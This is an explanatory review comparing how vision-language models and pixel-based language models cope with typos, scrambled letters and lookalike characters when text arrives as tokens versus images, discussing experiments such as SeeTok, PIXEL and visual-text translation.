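# How well vision-language models read misspelled words and distorted letters in images of text

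## What a misspelling does to text read as tokens and to text read as pixels

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs join a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, to a language model, which processes those numbers together with ordinary text and writes the output. People use VLMs to read scanned contracts, screenshots and photographs of notes. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns an image of text into characters, used to do that work. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners replacing traditional OCR systems, which don't use a large language model, with VLMs. Some researchers also convert digital text into images because an image can take up less of a model's input than the text would.

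Typists hit the wrong key or swap two letters, spammers write "rea11y" to get past a filter, and handwriting distorts letters. How these changes affect a model depends heavily on whether it reads the word as tokens or as pixels.

### The token route

A language model normally receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a list of values it learned in training. A common word usually has its own token, but a misspelled word usually doesn't, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces.

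*Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) uses a vocabulary of about 5,000 entries in which "really" is one token, but "rea11y", with the digit 1 in place of each l, is five: "re", "a", "1", "1" and "y". The two spellings look nearly the same to a person, but they share no tokens. In the same vocabulary, "language" is one token and "langauge" is four.

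A vocabulary larger than five thousand entries usually leaves fewer fragments, but it does not remove the problem. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is a single token, but the misspelling "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly". The second piece is rare, so a model has had little training on it. *TokSuite* (2025), a tokenizer comparison, found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more affected by noise. A typo such as "doctro" for "doctor" can replace a familiar token with an odd combination, whereas a tokenizer that always uses small pieces splits the correct and misspelled words more similarly.

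Misspellings also make the input longer. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, inserted typos into two English test sets and counted the tokens that BERT, an older text model, received. When the number of typos equalled 40% of the word count, the average input grew by 29.8% on film reviews and 29.1% on sentence pairs. Each extra token also changes the position of every token after it.

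Language models can often reassemble a word from its pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the model's attention mechanism carries information from a word's earlier pieces into its last piece, and later computations retrieve a representation of the whole word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) places this process in the early to middle layers. Even among ordinary words, 23% of those the tokenizer had split never became recoverable from their last piece. Misspelled words are presumably harder to reassemble, because their pieces seldom or never appeared next to each other in the training text.

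### The pixel route

A model can also read text as pixels. A photograph or scan is already an image, but digital text must first be rendered, which means that a program draws it as one. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes SeeTok, a system that feeds rendered text to existing VLMs. It draws 7-pixel type on a strip 14 pixels high and 3,584 pixels wide. The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from Alibaba, divides the strip into 256 image patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network then merges every four neighbouring patches into one visual token, which leaves 64. At this type size, a patch holds on average about 1.1 English text tokens, so one visual token covers four or five of them.

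In the Qwen2.5-VL design, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises it, the merged vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. A text token's embedding comes from a table whose neighbouring rows need not resemble each other, while a visual token's numbers are calculated from pixels, so an l and a 1 that look alike can yield similar numbers. Salesky and colleagues, whose own system computes its input from rendered text in much this way, call the result a continuous vocabulary.

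The amount of text a visual token covers depends on the model and the type size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement of encoder, merger and language model for the next generation of Qwen, but with larger patches. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of visual tokens for an image of height H and width W as H × W / (14 × 14 × 4) in Qwen2.5-VL and H × W / (16 × 16 × 4) in Qwen3-VL. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 visual tokens in the older model and 784 in the newer one. At headline size, a token covers a letter or two.

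Small type is harder for models to read, even when the spelling is correct. Online services often shrink large images before a model receives them, and *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that the more a service shrinks an image, the larger the text must be for the model to read it. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that very small fonts hurt accuracy on correctly spelled questions, and that Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting, hurt one large model's accuracy clearly more than standard fonts did. A test of misspellings in images therefore needs a control with the same text, correctly spelled, in the same font at the same size.

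Swapping two neighbouring letters in an image of text changes only the pixels under those letters, because together they take up the same width as before. An inserted letter pushes every later letter on the line to the right, and a deleted letter pulls them all to the left, so the patch boundaries cut through later words in new places even though those words are spelled correctly. The encoder also computes each patch's numbers partly from other patches, which spreads the effect of even a swap a little beyond the altered pixels.

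A shift of this kind is less disruptive than it sounds, because a word can begin at any point on a line and a model sees all these offsets in training. The offsets do still lower performance. Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023), in *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, studied PIXEL, a language model trained from the start on rendered text instead of tokens. When text was drawn as one continuous line, PIXEL received many nearly identical patches for the same few words. When Lotz and colleagues instead drew exactly two characters per patch and began each word on a new patch, a small version's average score on a set of English language tests rose from 71.0 to 75.4. Under that scheme, "language" occupies the patches "la", "ng", "ua" and "ge", and the swap in "langauge" changes only one of them. The extra g in "langguage" changes every patch after "ng", but the next word still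 begins on a new patch.

Other designs also limit the shift. The original PIXEL, in *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), can add extra space between words so that each patch belongs to only one word. Salesky and colleagues cut the line into overlapping slices. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each word as a separate image and adjusts the font size to the word's length. An ordinary VLM gets none of these adjustments when it reads a scanned page, whose layout is already fixed.

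Misspellings can affect the length of token and pixel inputs differently. Tang and colleagues found that the typo rate that lengthened BERT's token sequences by about 29% reduced PIXEL's patch count by about 1%, probably because deletions shorten a line slightly.

### Kinds of damage

Most experiments use synthetic typos, errors that a program inserts into clean text. The table lists the usual kinds, along with distorted glyphs, where the spelling is correct but the letters are misshapen.

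| Kind | What happens to the word | Example | What happens in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two neighbouring letters trade places | noise → nosie | Two letters change; the line keeps its width |
| Scramble | The inner letters change order; the first and last stay | standard → sdanartd | The inside of the word changes |
| Insertion | An extra letter appears | green → greenm | The rest of the line moves right |
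| Deletion | A letter disappears | colorless → coorless | The rest of the line moves left |
| Keyboard error | A neighbouring key takes the place of the right one | noise → noide | One letter changes |
| Random replacement | Arbitrary letters take the place of the right ones | standard → xkpmewqi | The whole word changes |
| Lookalike substitution | Similar-looking characters take the place of the right ones | really → rea11y | A few pixels change |
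| Distorted glyph | The spelling stays correct; the drawn shape is bent, cut, overlaid or handwritten | "standard" with a line through it | The letter shapes change |

The scramble and random examples are from Lee and colleagues, the swap and keyboard error from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), and the insertion and deletion from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Names vary a good deal between studies. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), surveying the field in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, found no agreed definition of a misspelling, and "noise", "typo" and "spelling mistake" often mean the same thing. The categories also overlap, because "keyboard error" refers to a cause, and a slip of the finger can produce an insertion as easily as a replacement.

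The severity of the errors varies even more than their names. A keyboard error leaves most of a word intact, whereas the random replacement used by Lee and colleagues leaves none of it, so a reader could recover "standard" from "xkpmewqi" only with help from the surrounding sentence. Percentages can also mislead, because studies count different things. Lee and colleagues change about 5% of the characters on a page, which for scrambles affects 7.3% of the English words. The generator from Zhao and colleagues, which Tang and colleagues also use, sets the number of typos as a percentage of the number of words. The average English page in Lee and colleagues' study has 599 words and 3,531 characters, so a 5% typo rate would put 30 typos on it, most of them in a single letter, and change around 1% of the characters.

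Crude synthetic typos may exaggerate how much everyday errors hurt. The same generator bases its typos on keyboard layouts, puts them more often in longer words and leaves numbers unchanged, since a typo in a number could change the right answer to a question. Readers judged 10 of 15 English sentences with its typos to be natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard. Language models also handled the keyboard-like typos better, possibly because real typos of this kind occur in their training text.

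Distorted letters and exact lookalikes don't allow a direct comparison of the two routes, because each can change one input without changing the other. Bending a letter changes the image but not the tokens. Replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter changes the tokens but may leave every pixel the same, in which case no model working from the image alone could detect the error.

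A "typographic attack" usually means a correctly spelled but misleading word placed in a picture. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note reading "taxi" beside a clock. Such an attack works when the model reads the word correctly and gives it too much weight, so it is a different problem from misspelling.

### Human reading of scrambled words

Papers on this subject often start from a text that spread on the internet in September 2003. It credits researchers at Cambridge University with discovering that letter order does not matter so long as "the frist and lsat ltteer be at the rghit pclae". Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such study there. He traced the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham.

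Scrambled words slow people down. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, recorded the eye movements of thirty students reading sentences in which about 40% of the words had transposed letters. The students read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell 11%, to 227, when inner letters were transposed, as in "probelm". It fell to 189 when the transpositions were at the end of words and to 163 when they were at the beginning. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, though half of them reported not understanding a few words.

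Replaced letters slow readers far more than transposed letters do. Rayner and colleagues describe earlier work in which reading time doubled when lookalikes replaced a word's inner letters ("pncblem" for "problem") and tripled when the new letters looked different ("prkylem").

The popular text is also unusually easy to read. Davis points out that 8 of the 15 words in one of its sentences are intact, and most of those are short grammatical words that show the sentence's structure. The letters that move usually don't move far, the scrambled words often keep their sound, and the reader can guess what comes next. When he scrambled a news headline by the same rule, "the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient" became "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet".

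Scrambled words are recoverable partly because few words become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found 1,372 such words among 1,094,782 distinct forms in a large collection of British English, about 0.12%. Context settles most of these cases. Given only the rest of the sentence, BERT preferred the right candidate 96.58% of the time, though the rest of the sentence was clean, unlike on a badly damaged page. A model's learned expectation of which words are likely, independent of what the image shows, is called a language prior. A model with a strong language prior can arrive at the intended word without registering the order of the letters very precisely, which helps in some tasks but not in others.

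### Four meanings of robustness

Lee and colleagues report that a VLM shown "prbolem" often returns "problem". Studies that all claim to measure robustness would score this output in different ways.

Many studies put a question with typos in an image and measure whether the model still answers correctly. If the model turns "prbolem" into "problem" at some stage, it has done what the user wanted, and nobody checks whether the misspelling affected it in any other way.

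In exact transcription, replacing a misspelled word with its correct spelling is an error, which Lee and colleagues call rewriting. Legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts can all need exact transcription. Lee and colleagues' benchmark, FaithC4, consists of 1,455 rendered pages with planted errors, and the reference text contains those errors. The share of scrambled English words that were rewritten ranged from none to well over half across the VLMs they tested.

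When the task is correction rather than transcription, "problem" is right and a faithful "prbolem" is wrong. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) separates detecting an error in an image from correcting it. The distinction matters in practice because a model that returns "problem" without flagging the error supplies the right word but leaves a proofreader unaware that the original contains a mistake.

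If a correctly spelled "problem" is missing a stroke from its b, the correct reading is still "problem". Giving that reading is weak evidence that a model sees letters well, because its language prior could have supplied the b. Random letter strings are a stricter test because expectations about words cannot help.

Prompts do not always specify whether to keep or correct misspellings. Lee and colleagues asked general-purpose VLMs to extract all text from the image and deliberately did not mention errors. Models are also inconsistent. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that one model, reading old Uruguayan documents, corrected the misspelled Spanish word "avejas" but left the misspelled "permamentes" unchanged.

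### The measures

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure for copying. It compares the output with a reference text and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the image reads "we cannot solve this prbolem today" and the model returns the sentence with "problem". One word of six is wrong, so the WER is 1/6, or 16.7%. If the model also drops "today", the WER is 2/6, or 33.3%. Both scores assume that the reference keeps the misspelling. Scored against the correctly spelled sentence, the first output would have a WER of zero, and the model's correction would look like perfect reading.

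Edit-distance similarity takes the smallest number of single-character edits that turn the output into the reference, divides it by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. Turning "problem" into "prbolem" takes two edits, which lower the similarity less when the text is longer. The similarity is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71, for the word alone and 1 − 2/34, or 0.94, for the whole sentence, which has 34 characters including spaces.

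Lee and colleagues report how much WER rises from clean to damaged pages. These rises look small because scrambling affects only 7.3% of the words on an English page. A model that rewrote every scrambled word and read the rest as well as before would add only about 7.3 percentage points to its WER. A rise of three points can therefore mean that the model rewrote many of the scrambled words, although new errors in the undamaged words also contribute to the rise.

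Studies of task accuracy report either the accuracy itself or the relative accuracy loss, the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses on damaged text:

relative accuracy loss = (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) / clean accuracy

*PromptRobust* (2023) calls this the performance drop rate and uses it instead of the plain difference because baseline performance varies across models and datasets. A negative value means the model did better on the damaged text.

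Even without typos, a model's accuracy can differ greatly between text and images of the same text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Xing and colleagues measured 61.91% for a small Qwen2.5-VL model that received typo-free questions as text and 32.31% for the same model, without further training, when it received them as images. If typos lowered both scores by a hypothetical six points, the relative loss would be 9.7% for text and 18.6% for images.

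Relative loss can also make a weak model look robust, so a small loss is informative only alongside the model's clean accuracy. Random answering scores 25% on such an exam. The image route starts only about seven points above that, so its relative loss would be roughly 23% if it fell to chance. The text route could lose up to 60% of its clean accuracy before reaching chance.

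## Tests that give one model the same damaged text as tokens and as an image

The most direct way to compare token and image input is to damage a set of questions once, give them to the same model in both forms, and count the right answers for each. Only one published experiment on an ordinary VLM appears to come close to this design. Xing and colleagues ran it on SeeTok, their system for feeding 7-pixel rendered text to a VLM.

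### Training a model to take its questions from images

SeeTok's main version uses Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model with about three billion parameters. Without further training, this model averaged 37.32 on five language tests when given text and 27.27 when given images of the same text. Xing and colleagues argue that the model can read the words in the images, but its training seldom included instructions in that form, so it doesn't treat them as instructions to follow.

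Their remedy was LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They trained on 658,000 instructions with answers, drawing each instruction as an image and leaving the answer as text. They added weights to the vision encoder and the language model, but not to the small merging network between them. Training that network as well cut the score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, from 43.53 to 37.02, slightly below the original model's 37.55.

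After tuning, the five-test average with images was 37.77, which the paper describes as matching the text baseline. That average depends heavily on SST5, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews and where SeeTok led by 15.60 points. Without SST5, the averages are 39.4 for text and 36.1 for SeeTok. The largest deficit was on MMLU, where tuning raised the image score from 32.31% to 52.52%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the text score of 61.91%. The MMLU image score rose with more training data, from 41.22% with 9,000 examples to 49.00% with 145,000.

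### The robustness test

Xing and colleagues ran their robustness test on MMLU with three kinds of damage. Character noise either shuffled letters within words, in groups of two, three or five, or inserted, deleted and replaced characters, including spaces and punctuation. One of their illustrations begins "Teh mornnig sun fltierd trough the teers". The visual attack replaced each letter with a similar-looking one, such as ê for e, with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Word-level noise used the same three probabilities to replace words with synonyms, reorder them and delete them.

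In every condition, SeeTok lost less accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL 3B did when reading tokens, and the difference grew as the damage got worse. The paper attributes this to typos disrupting tokens more than pixels. But it shows the drops only in a chart and gives no accuracy figures for damaged text, so readers have to work out from the clean scores what the drops could mean.

SeeTok scores 9.39 points lower than the token route on undamaged text, so it answers more damaged questions correctly only where the token route loses over 9.39 points more than SeeTok does. If noise lowered the token route's score by 12 points and SeeTok's by 4, SeeTok would still score lower, at 48.52% against 49.91%. A user who wants right answers can therefore do better by sending the text as tokens, even when SeeTok loses less.

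SeeTok also has less to lose because it starts from a lower score. Before falling to the 25% that guessing earns, the token route can lose 36.91 points and SeeTok 27.52, about three quarters as many. If noise removed half of each model's margin over guessing, the token route would lose 18.5 points and SeeTok 13.8. This difference would grow with heavier noise, up to 9.39 points when both models are guessing, even if the two routes were equally robust. The evidence therefore favours SeeTok only where its drop is well under three quarters of the token route's. The paper's phrase "markedly smaller" suggests that this is often so, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

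The word-level results raise a doubt about the explanation. Replacing "coffee" with "java" gives the tokenizer no unfamiliar word to break up, yet SeeTok's drop was still smaller. Its lower starting point or its extra training probably accounts for part of that advantage, and could also account for part of its advantage on misspellings.

The lookalike condition fits the paper's explanation better, but it is an easy case for a model that reads text as an image. At a type size of 7 pixels, the accent that turns e into ê can occupy only a pixel or two, while the tokenizer treats ê as a different character. The test shows that a model reading pixels can overlook an accent, which is useful against spammers but is little evidence of how well it handles ordinary typing errors.

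SeeTok also had extra training that the model reading tokens did not, so the comparison varies more than the form of the input. The paper controls for this training only on clean text. Tuning Qwen2.5-VL on a smaller set of 145,000 instructions, given as text, moved its MMLU score from 61.91% to 62.21%. SeeTok's weights, tuned on images of those instructions, scored 62.34% when given the exam as text. The tuning therefore barely affected performance on clean text. Its effect on how the model handles typos is unknown, and running the tuned model on the damaged exam as both tokens and images would settle it. The paper also supports its robustness claim by showing that damaged and clean sentences get more similar internal representations as images than as tokens, but this doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

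### Unscrambling single words

In a separate test in the same paper, the models had to unscramble 3,200 jumbled words, for example turning "nad" into "and". The untuned model solved 350 (10.94%) as tokens and 380 (11.87%) as images, and SeeTok solved 400 (12.50%). Each score has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the ranking is weak evidence for the consistent improvement that Xing and colleagues describe.

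These models may still be able to read scrambled text, since the test supplied no sentence around the word and could move any letter, including the first and last. Sperduti and Moreo trained versions of BERT on text with only the inner letters scrambled and on text with whole words scrambled. Scrambling the inner letters kept most of the information, in that longer training could recover performance, while scrambling whole words lost some of it. *Word Form Matters* (2025), a study of how language models process scrambled text, describes earlier work in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed heavily scrambled words from tokens.

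The low scores suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model seldom rebuilds a word from its letters alone, whether it receives them as tokens or as an image. When SeeTok answers an exam question full of scrambled words, it presumably uses the surrounding sentence or chooses the right option without recovering every word. Images helped more with the simpler task of counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. The untuned model was right 57.99% of the time with tokens and 63.83% with images.

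### How large the modality gap is

The modality gap is the accuracy a model loses when clean text is given as an image instead of tokens. In every paired typo test, images have to make up this loss before they can give higher accuracy than tokens. The gap in SeeTok is 9.39 points, but the same base model has done much better elsewhere, so using images doesn't necessarily cause a loss that large.

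*VISTA-Bench* has 1,500 questions, each available as typed text and as an image 800 pixels wide. A thousand come with a picture to interpret, and the other 500 are knowledge questions from MMLU with no picture. On those 500, Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 56.6% with text and 54.8% with images, a loss of 1.8 points without any tuning. The untuned model lost 29.6 points in SeeTok's setup.

The two setups differ in several ways that could explain this. *VISTA-Bench* uses type from 9 to 48 points and a typed prompt telling the model to answer the question in the image, whereas SeeTok puts the instruction in the image too. The image settings for Qwen2.5-VL in *VISTA-Bench* also enlarge small images until they fill at least 1,280 visual tokens, while a SeeTok strip fills 64. SeeTok is designed partly to save computation and needs 4.43 times fewer tokens than text does, and this compression probably explains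 much of its disadvantage on MMLU. In a typo test with larger type, the model might score about equally on text and images before any typos are added.

Two other studies measured the gap on MMLU itself. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on seven benchmarks, using images of 1,280 by 720 pixels. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models and counted only questions whose letters and digits the model had first transcribed perfectly. All the tests in the table below used correctly spelled text, and a positive gap means the model did better with text as tokens than as an image.

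| Model | Source | Text (%) | Image (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, untuned | Xing and colleagues | 61.91 | 32.31 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, tuned for the image score only | Xing and colleagues | 61.91 | 52.52 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, untuned | *VISTA-Bench* | 56.6 | 54.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Sun and colleagues | 67.80 | 67.36 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | van Sprang and colleagues | 72.6 | 72.9 | −0.3 |
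| Qwen3-VL 8B | Sun and colleagues | 78.44 | 71.01 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | *VISTA-Bench* | 83.2 | 70.2 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sun and colleagues | 92.33 | 90.93 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | van Sprang and colleagues | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | van Sprang and colleagues | 90.1 | 85.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | *VISTA-Bench* | 90.0 | 89.4 | 0.6 |

The gap depends heavily on the test. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 13.0 points in one study and 1.4 in the other, on the same kind of question. The images probably account for much of this difference. In *VISTA-Bench*, 37% of all images have 9-point type and 32% use the handwriting-style Brush Script, while Sun and colleagues use a plain font by default. When they varied the font, accuracy changed by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. The prompt also matters a good deal. InternVL3-8B, an open model, scored 59.83%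 on MMLU with text, 33.93% when the instruction and question were both in the image, and 69.09% when the question was in the image and the instruction was typed.

The kind of task matters at least as much. Lyu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *PixelWorld*, found that GPT-4o lost only 0.59 points on grade-school science questions when it read them as images instead of text, and under 5 points on two collections of language-understanding tests. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, it lost more than 25 points. Smaller models lost more even on easy material. Qwen2-VL 2B fell from 68.61% to 46.88% on the science questions. Lyu and colleagues added visual noise to their images to imitate a camera, so these gaps are partly due to the noise.

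Models can also score higher with images than with text. Sun and colleagues asked models questions about research papers, giving them either the extracted text or images of the original pages. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 53.27% with the text and 70.75% with the pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that such pages resemble documents in the models' training data, and models mostly scored lower with synthetic images of the same papers than with the real pages. This is a reason for caution about any typo experiment that draws plain text on a white background, including SeeTok's.

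### Why models lose accuracy on clean images

*VISTA-Bench* provides evidence that reading errors contribute to the accuracy gap between text and image input. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the gap was 3.1 percentage points overall, but 7.7 with 9-point type and 9.2 with Brush Script, and it nearly vanished with larger standard fonts. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 59.1% overall with the original text and 52.3% with images. Giving it transcripts of the images made by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a recent OCR model, raised accuracy from 52.3% to 56.0%, so better reading recovered over half of the loss. With transcripts from Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, accuracy was only 33.2%.

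The paper interprets the 3.1 points still missing after good OCR as a sign that the gap goes beyond recognition. Some of that remainder may still be reading error, because OCR models also make mistakes and a transcript can lose the layout of a formula or table.

Sun and colleagues put most of the blame elsewhere. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 93.56% with text and 30.71% with images. Its answers averaged 618 characters with text and 32 with images. In one example, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours, and the problem asks how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall. Given text, the model worked out that one hour and 6 miles remained and answered 6. Given the image, it answered 12 with no working.

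Their classification of 4,195 errors fits this account. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares for wrong facts and faulty reasoning hardly changed. The word error rate of a model's transcripts correlated only weakly with its accuracy on the task (−0.24). A model can evidently transcribe well and answer badly, or the reverse, which is one reason transcription scores can't replace answering scores when the text contains typos.

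The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They collected a model's own worked solutions to the text version of GSM8K, kept those with correct answers, and trained the model to produce the same solutions from images. When they trained only the language model, accuracy with images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%. This could hardly have worked if the vision encoder had been failing to pass on the numbers in the problems. But training only the vision encoder also raised accuracy, to 85.29%, so the experiment doesn't isolate a single faulty part. Sun and colleagues describe their evidence for shortened reasoning as less than fully causal.

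These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each study found the cause that its materials were most likely to expose. The standard prompt in *VISTA-Bench* asks only for the letter of the right option, so most models do little reasoning that could be cut short, and many of the benchmark's images are hard to read. GSM8K problems are short and legible but need several steps of arithmetic.

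Neither cause explains the whole gap. Van Sprang and colleagues excluded misread questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format, and most models still did better with text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4% on a set of arithmetic problems as text and 50.5% on the same problems as images. The models may still have written fewer steps for images despite the instruction, so shortened reasoning may still affect these results. They also found that fonts made no difference, which seems to contradict the 47-point swing. This may be because they excluded the questions that a difficult font caused the model to misread.

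Shorter reasoning on image inputs matters for typos as well as for arithmetic. A model that writes out its working can correct a misspelled question before solving it, while a model that answers immediately has less opportunity to do so. Typos may therefore do more harm in images than misreading alone would cause. A test that requires one-letter answers would miss this effect because it removes the working from both the token and image versions.

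### Current commercial models

No published study appears to have given a current commercial model the same misspelled questions both as text and as images. The newest commercial models in the clean-text comparisons are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their makers have since released others. The other paired typo test, by Tang and colleagues, gave the same damaged sentences to two small research models: BERT, which read them as tokens, and PIXEL, which read them as images.

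Judging by the clean-text results, the image route would have to make up only about 0.6 points on knowledge questions to come out ahead for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compared with 9.39 for SeeTok. But there may be little to gain, because larger models also have less trouble with broken-up words on the token route. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) made every character of the GSM8K problems a separate token. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of them, compared with 94.1% under normal tokenization, and Llama3.1-70B fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. The problems were spelled correctly, so the experiment shows only that these models can still solve most of them without the familiar tokens.

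If everyday typos lower a model's score by only a few points whether it reads the text as tokens or as an image, a small test won't show which format suffers more. At 90% accuracy, a score from 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than twice the gap that *VISTA-Bench* found for Gemini on its 500 knowledge questions. A useful experiment would need several thousand questions, or damage severe enough that people would struggle to read the text too.

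## Tests on language models trained from the start on rendered text

Researchers were training small language models on images of text several years before SeeTok fed rendered questions to an existing VLM. These pixel-based models allow a fairer comparison in one respect, because researchers can test one against a token model of similar size, trained on much the same text, using the same typos. Most of the pixel-based models have around a hundred million parameters, compared with three billion for the VLM behind SeeTok, and they read clean type in a font used in their training.

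### Translation from images of sentences

PIXEL, the pixel-based model in several of these tests, took its approach from a translation system that Salesky and colleagues built in 2021. The system cuts an image of the sentence into overlapping slices, and a small image-processing network converts each slice into a vector. An ordinary translation model takes these vectors in place of token embeddings and outputs English tokens. Salesky and colleagues trained one system for each of seven languages, on about 200,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. For comparison, they trained token models and tuned the vocabulary size for each language.

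The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. On undamaged text, the image models trailed the token models by 0.4 to 1.3 points in six languages and led by 1.5 in German. The researchers then damaged the source text, altering each word with a probability between 10% and 100%. The table shows the scores at 100%, where the program altered every word it could, since swaps apply only to words of two or more letters and scrambles to words of four or more.

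| Damage | Source language | Tokens, clean | Image, clean | Tokens, damaged | Image, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | German | 33.6 | 35.1 | 1.9 | 25.9 |
| Swap | French | 36.7 | 36.2 | 2.4 | 22.0 |
| Scramble | German | 33.6 | 35.1 | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| Scramble | French | 36.7 | 36.2 | 6.9 | 18.3 |
| Latin lookalikes for Cyrillic letters | Russian | 25.4 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 22.0 |
| Added vowel marks | Arabic | 32.1 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 25.2 |
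| Numbers for letters (l33tspeak) | German | 33.6 | 35.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The image model did worse when more of the picture changed. Replacing Cyrillic letters with similar-looking Latin ones barely changes the image, and the image model lost 3 points while the token model lost nearly 24. Arabic vowel marks add only a few dark pixels, but they break up the letter sequences that the tokenizer matches. Scrambles hurt the image model more than swaps did, even though scrambles leave short words unchanged, presumably because a scramble moves more letters in each word. The token model did slightly better on scrambles than on swaps, probably because more words stayed intact.

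L33tspeak replaces letters with numbers by convention as much as by resemblance. A 4, for example, doesn't look much like an a. The image models led by over 5 points when up to 30% of words were altered this way, but neither kind of model could translate when every word was altered.

This robustness might have come from the overlapping slices rather than the pixels. To check, Salesky and colleagues trained a model without images, cutting the text into overlapping three-letter sequences and giving each its own vocabulary entry. On clean German this model scored 34.6, close to the image model. When half the words contained a swap, its score fell to 10.8, below the ordinary token model's 13.1 and far below the image model's 29.4. The advantage therefore came from rendering the text as images.

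A spellchecker is a much simpler remedy, and it sometimes works. Running the French text with swapped letters through the Google Docs spellchecker raised the token model's score from 2.4 to 23.8, slightly above the image model's 22.0 without a spellchecker. In German, the spellchecker left the token model at 1.9 and lowered the image model from 25.9 to 14.1, because wrong corrections added new errors. Another remedy, varying how the tokenizer splits words during training, typically added about 4 points on the lookalike and vowel-mark tests, much less than the gaps of over 20 points in the table.

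The advantage was far smaller on naturally occurring errors. On Reddit comments, which contain typos, slang and odd spacing, the image model scored 26.3 for French against 26.4 for the token model, and 20.4 for German against 18.2. On Russian patent text, which contains many scanning errors, it scored 10.5 against 9.9. The image model already had most of its German lead on clean text. All the models had been trained on TED talks, so the unfamiliar subject matter lowered every score and may have hidden some of the effect of the misspellings. Even so, a test that alters every word can greatly exaggerate how much ordinary users would benefit from pixels.

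### PIXEL and masked patches

*Language Modelling with Pixels* introduced PIXEL in 2022. Unlike the translation system, which learned one task from scratch, PIXEL first learns written English in general and then adapts to particular tasks, as BERT does. BERT learns by guessing hidden tokens. PIXEL's training hides a quarter of the image patches in a line of text, in runs of up to six, and the model has to redraw the missing pixels. To do this well, it needs some idea of which word belongs in the gap. It trained on about 3.1 billion words from Wikipedia and books, roughly the same material as BERT. For a task such as sorting film reviews, the researchers replace the part that draws patches with a small classifier and fine-tune the model on labelled examples.

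PIXEL is weaker than BERT on clean English, averaging 74.1 against 80.0 on GLUE, a set of English language tests. The paper reports results on damaged text for two tasks, labelling each word's part of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most kinds of misspelling had little effect on either model's part-of-speech labels. The exception was replacing letters with lookalikes, which cut BERT's accuracy to 38% while PIXEL's stayed above 92%. Both models got worse at the sentence task as the noise became heavier, but PIXEL declined less.

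The fine-tuning examples contained the same kinds of damage as the test, so both models could learn to cope with it, yet BERT still scored only 38%. BERT's tokenizer replaces characters it doesn't know with a generic "unknown" token. It probably replaced many of the lookalikes this way, which left BERT nothing to learn from. The result doesn't show how either model would handle typos it hadn't been fine-tuned on.

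### PIXEL and BERT on keyboard typos

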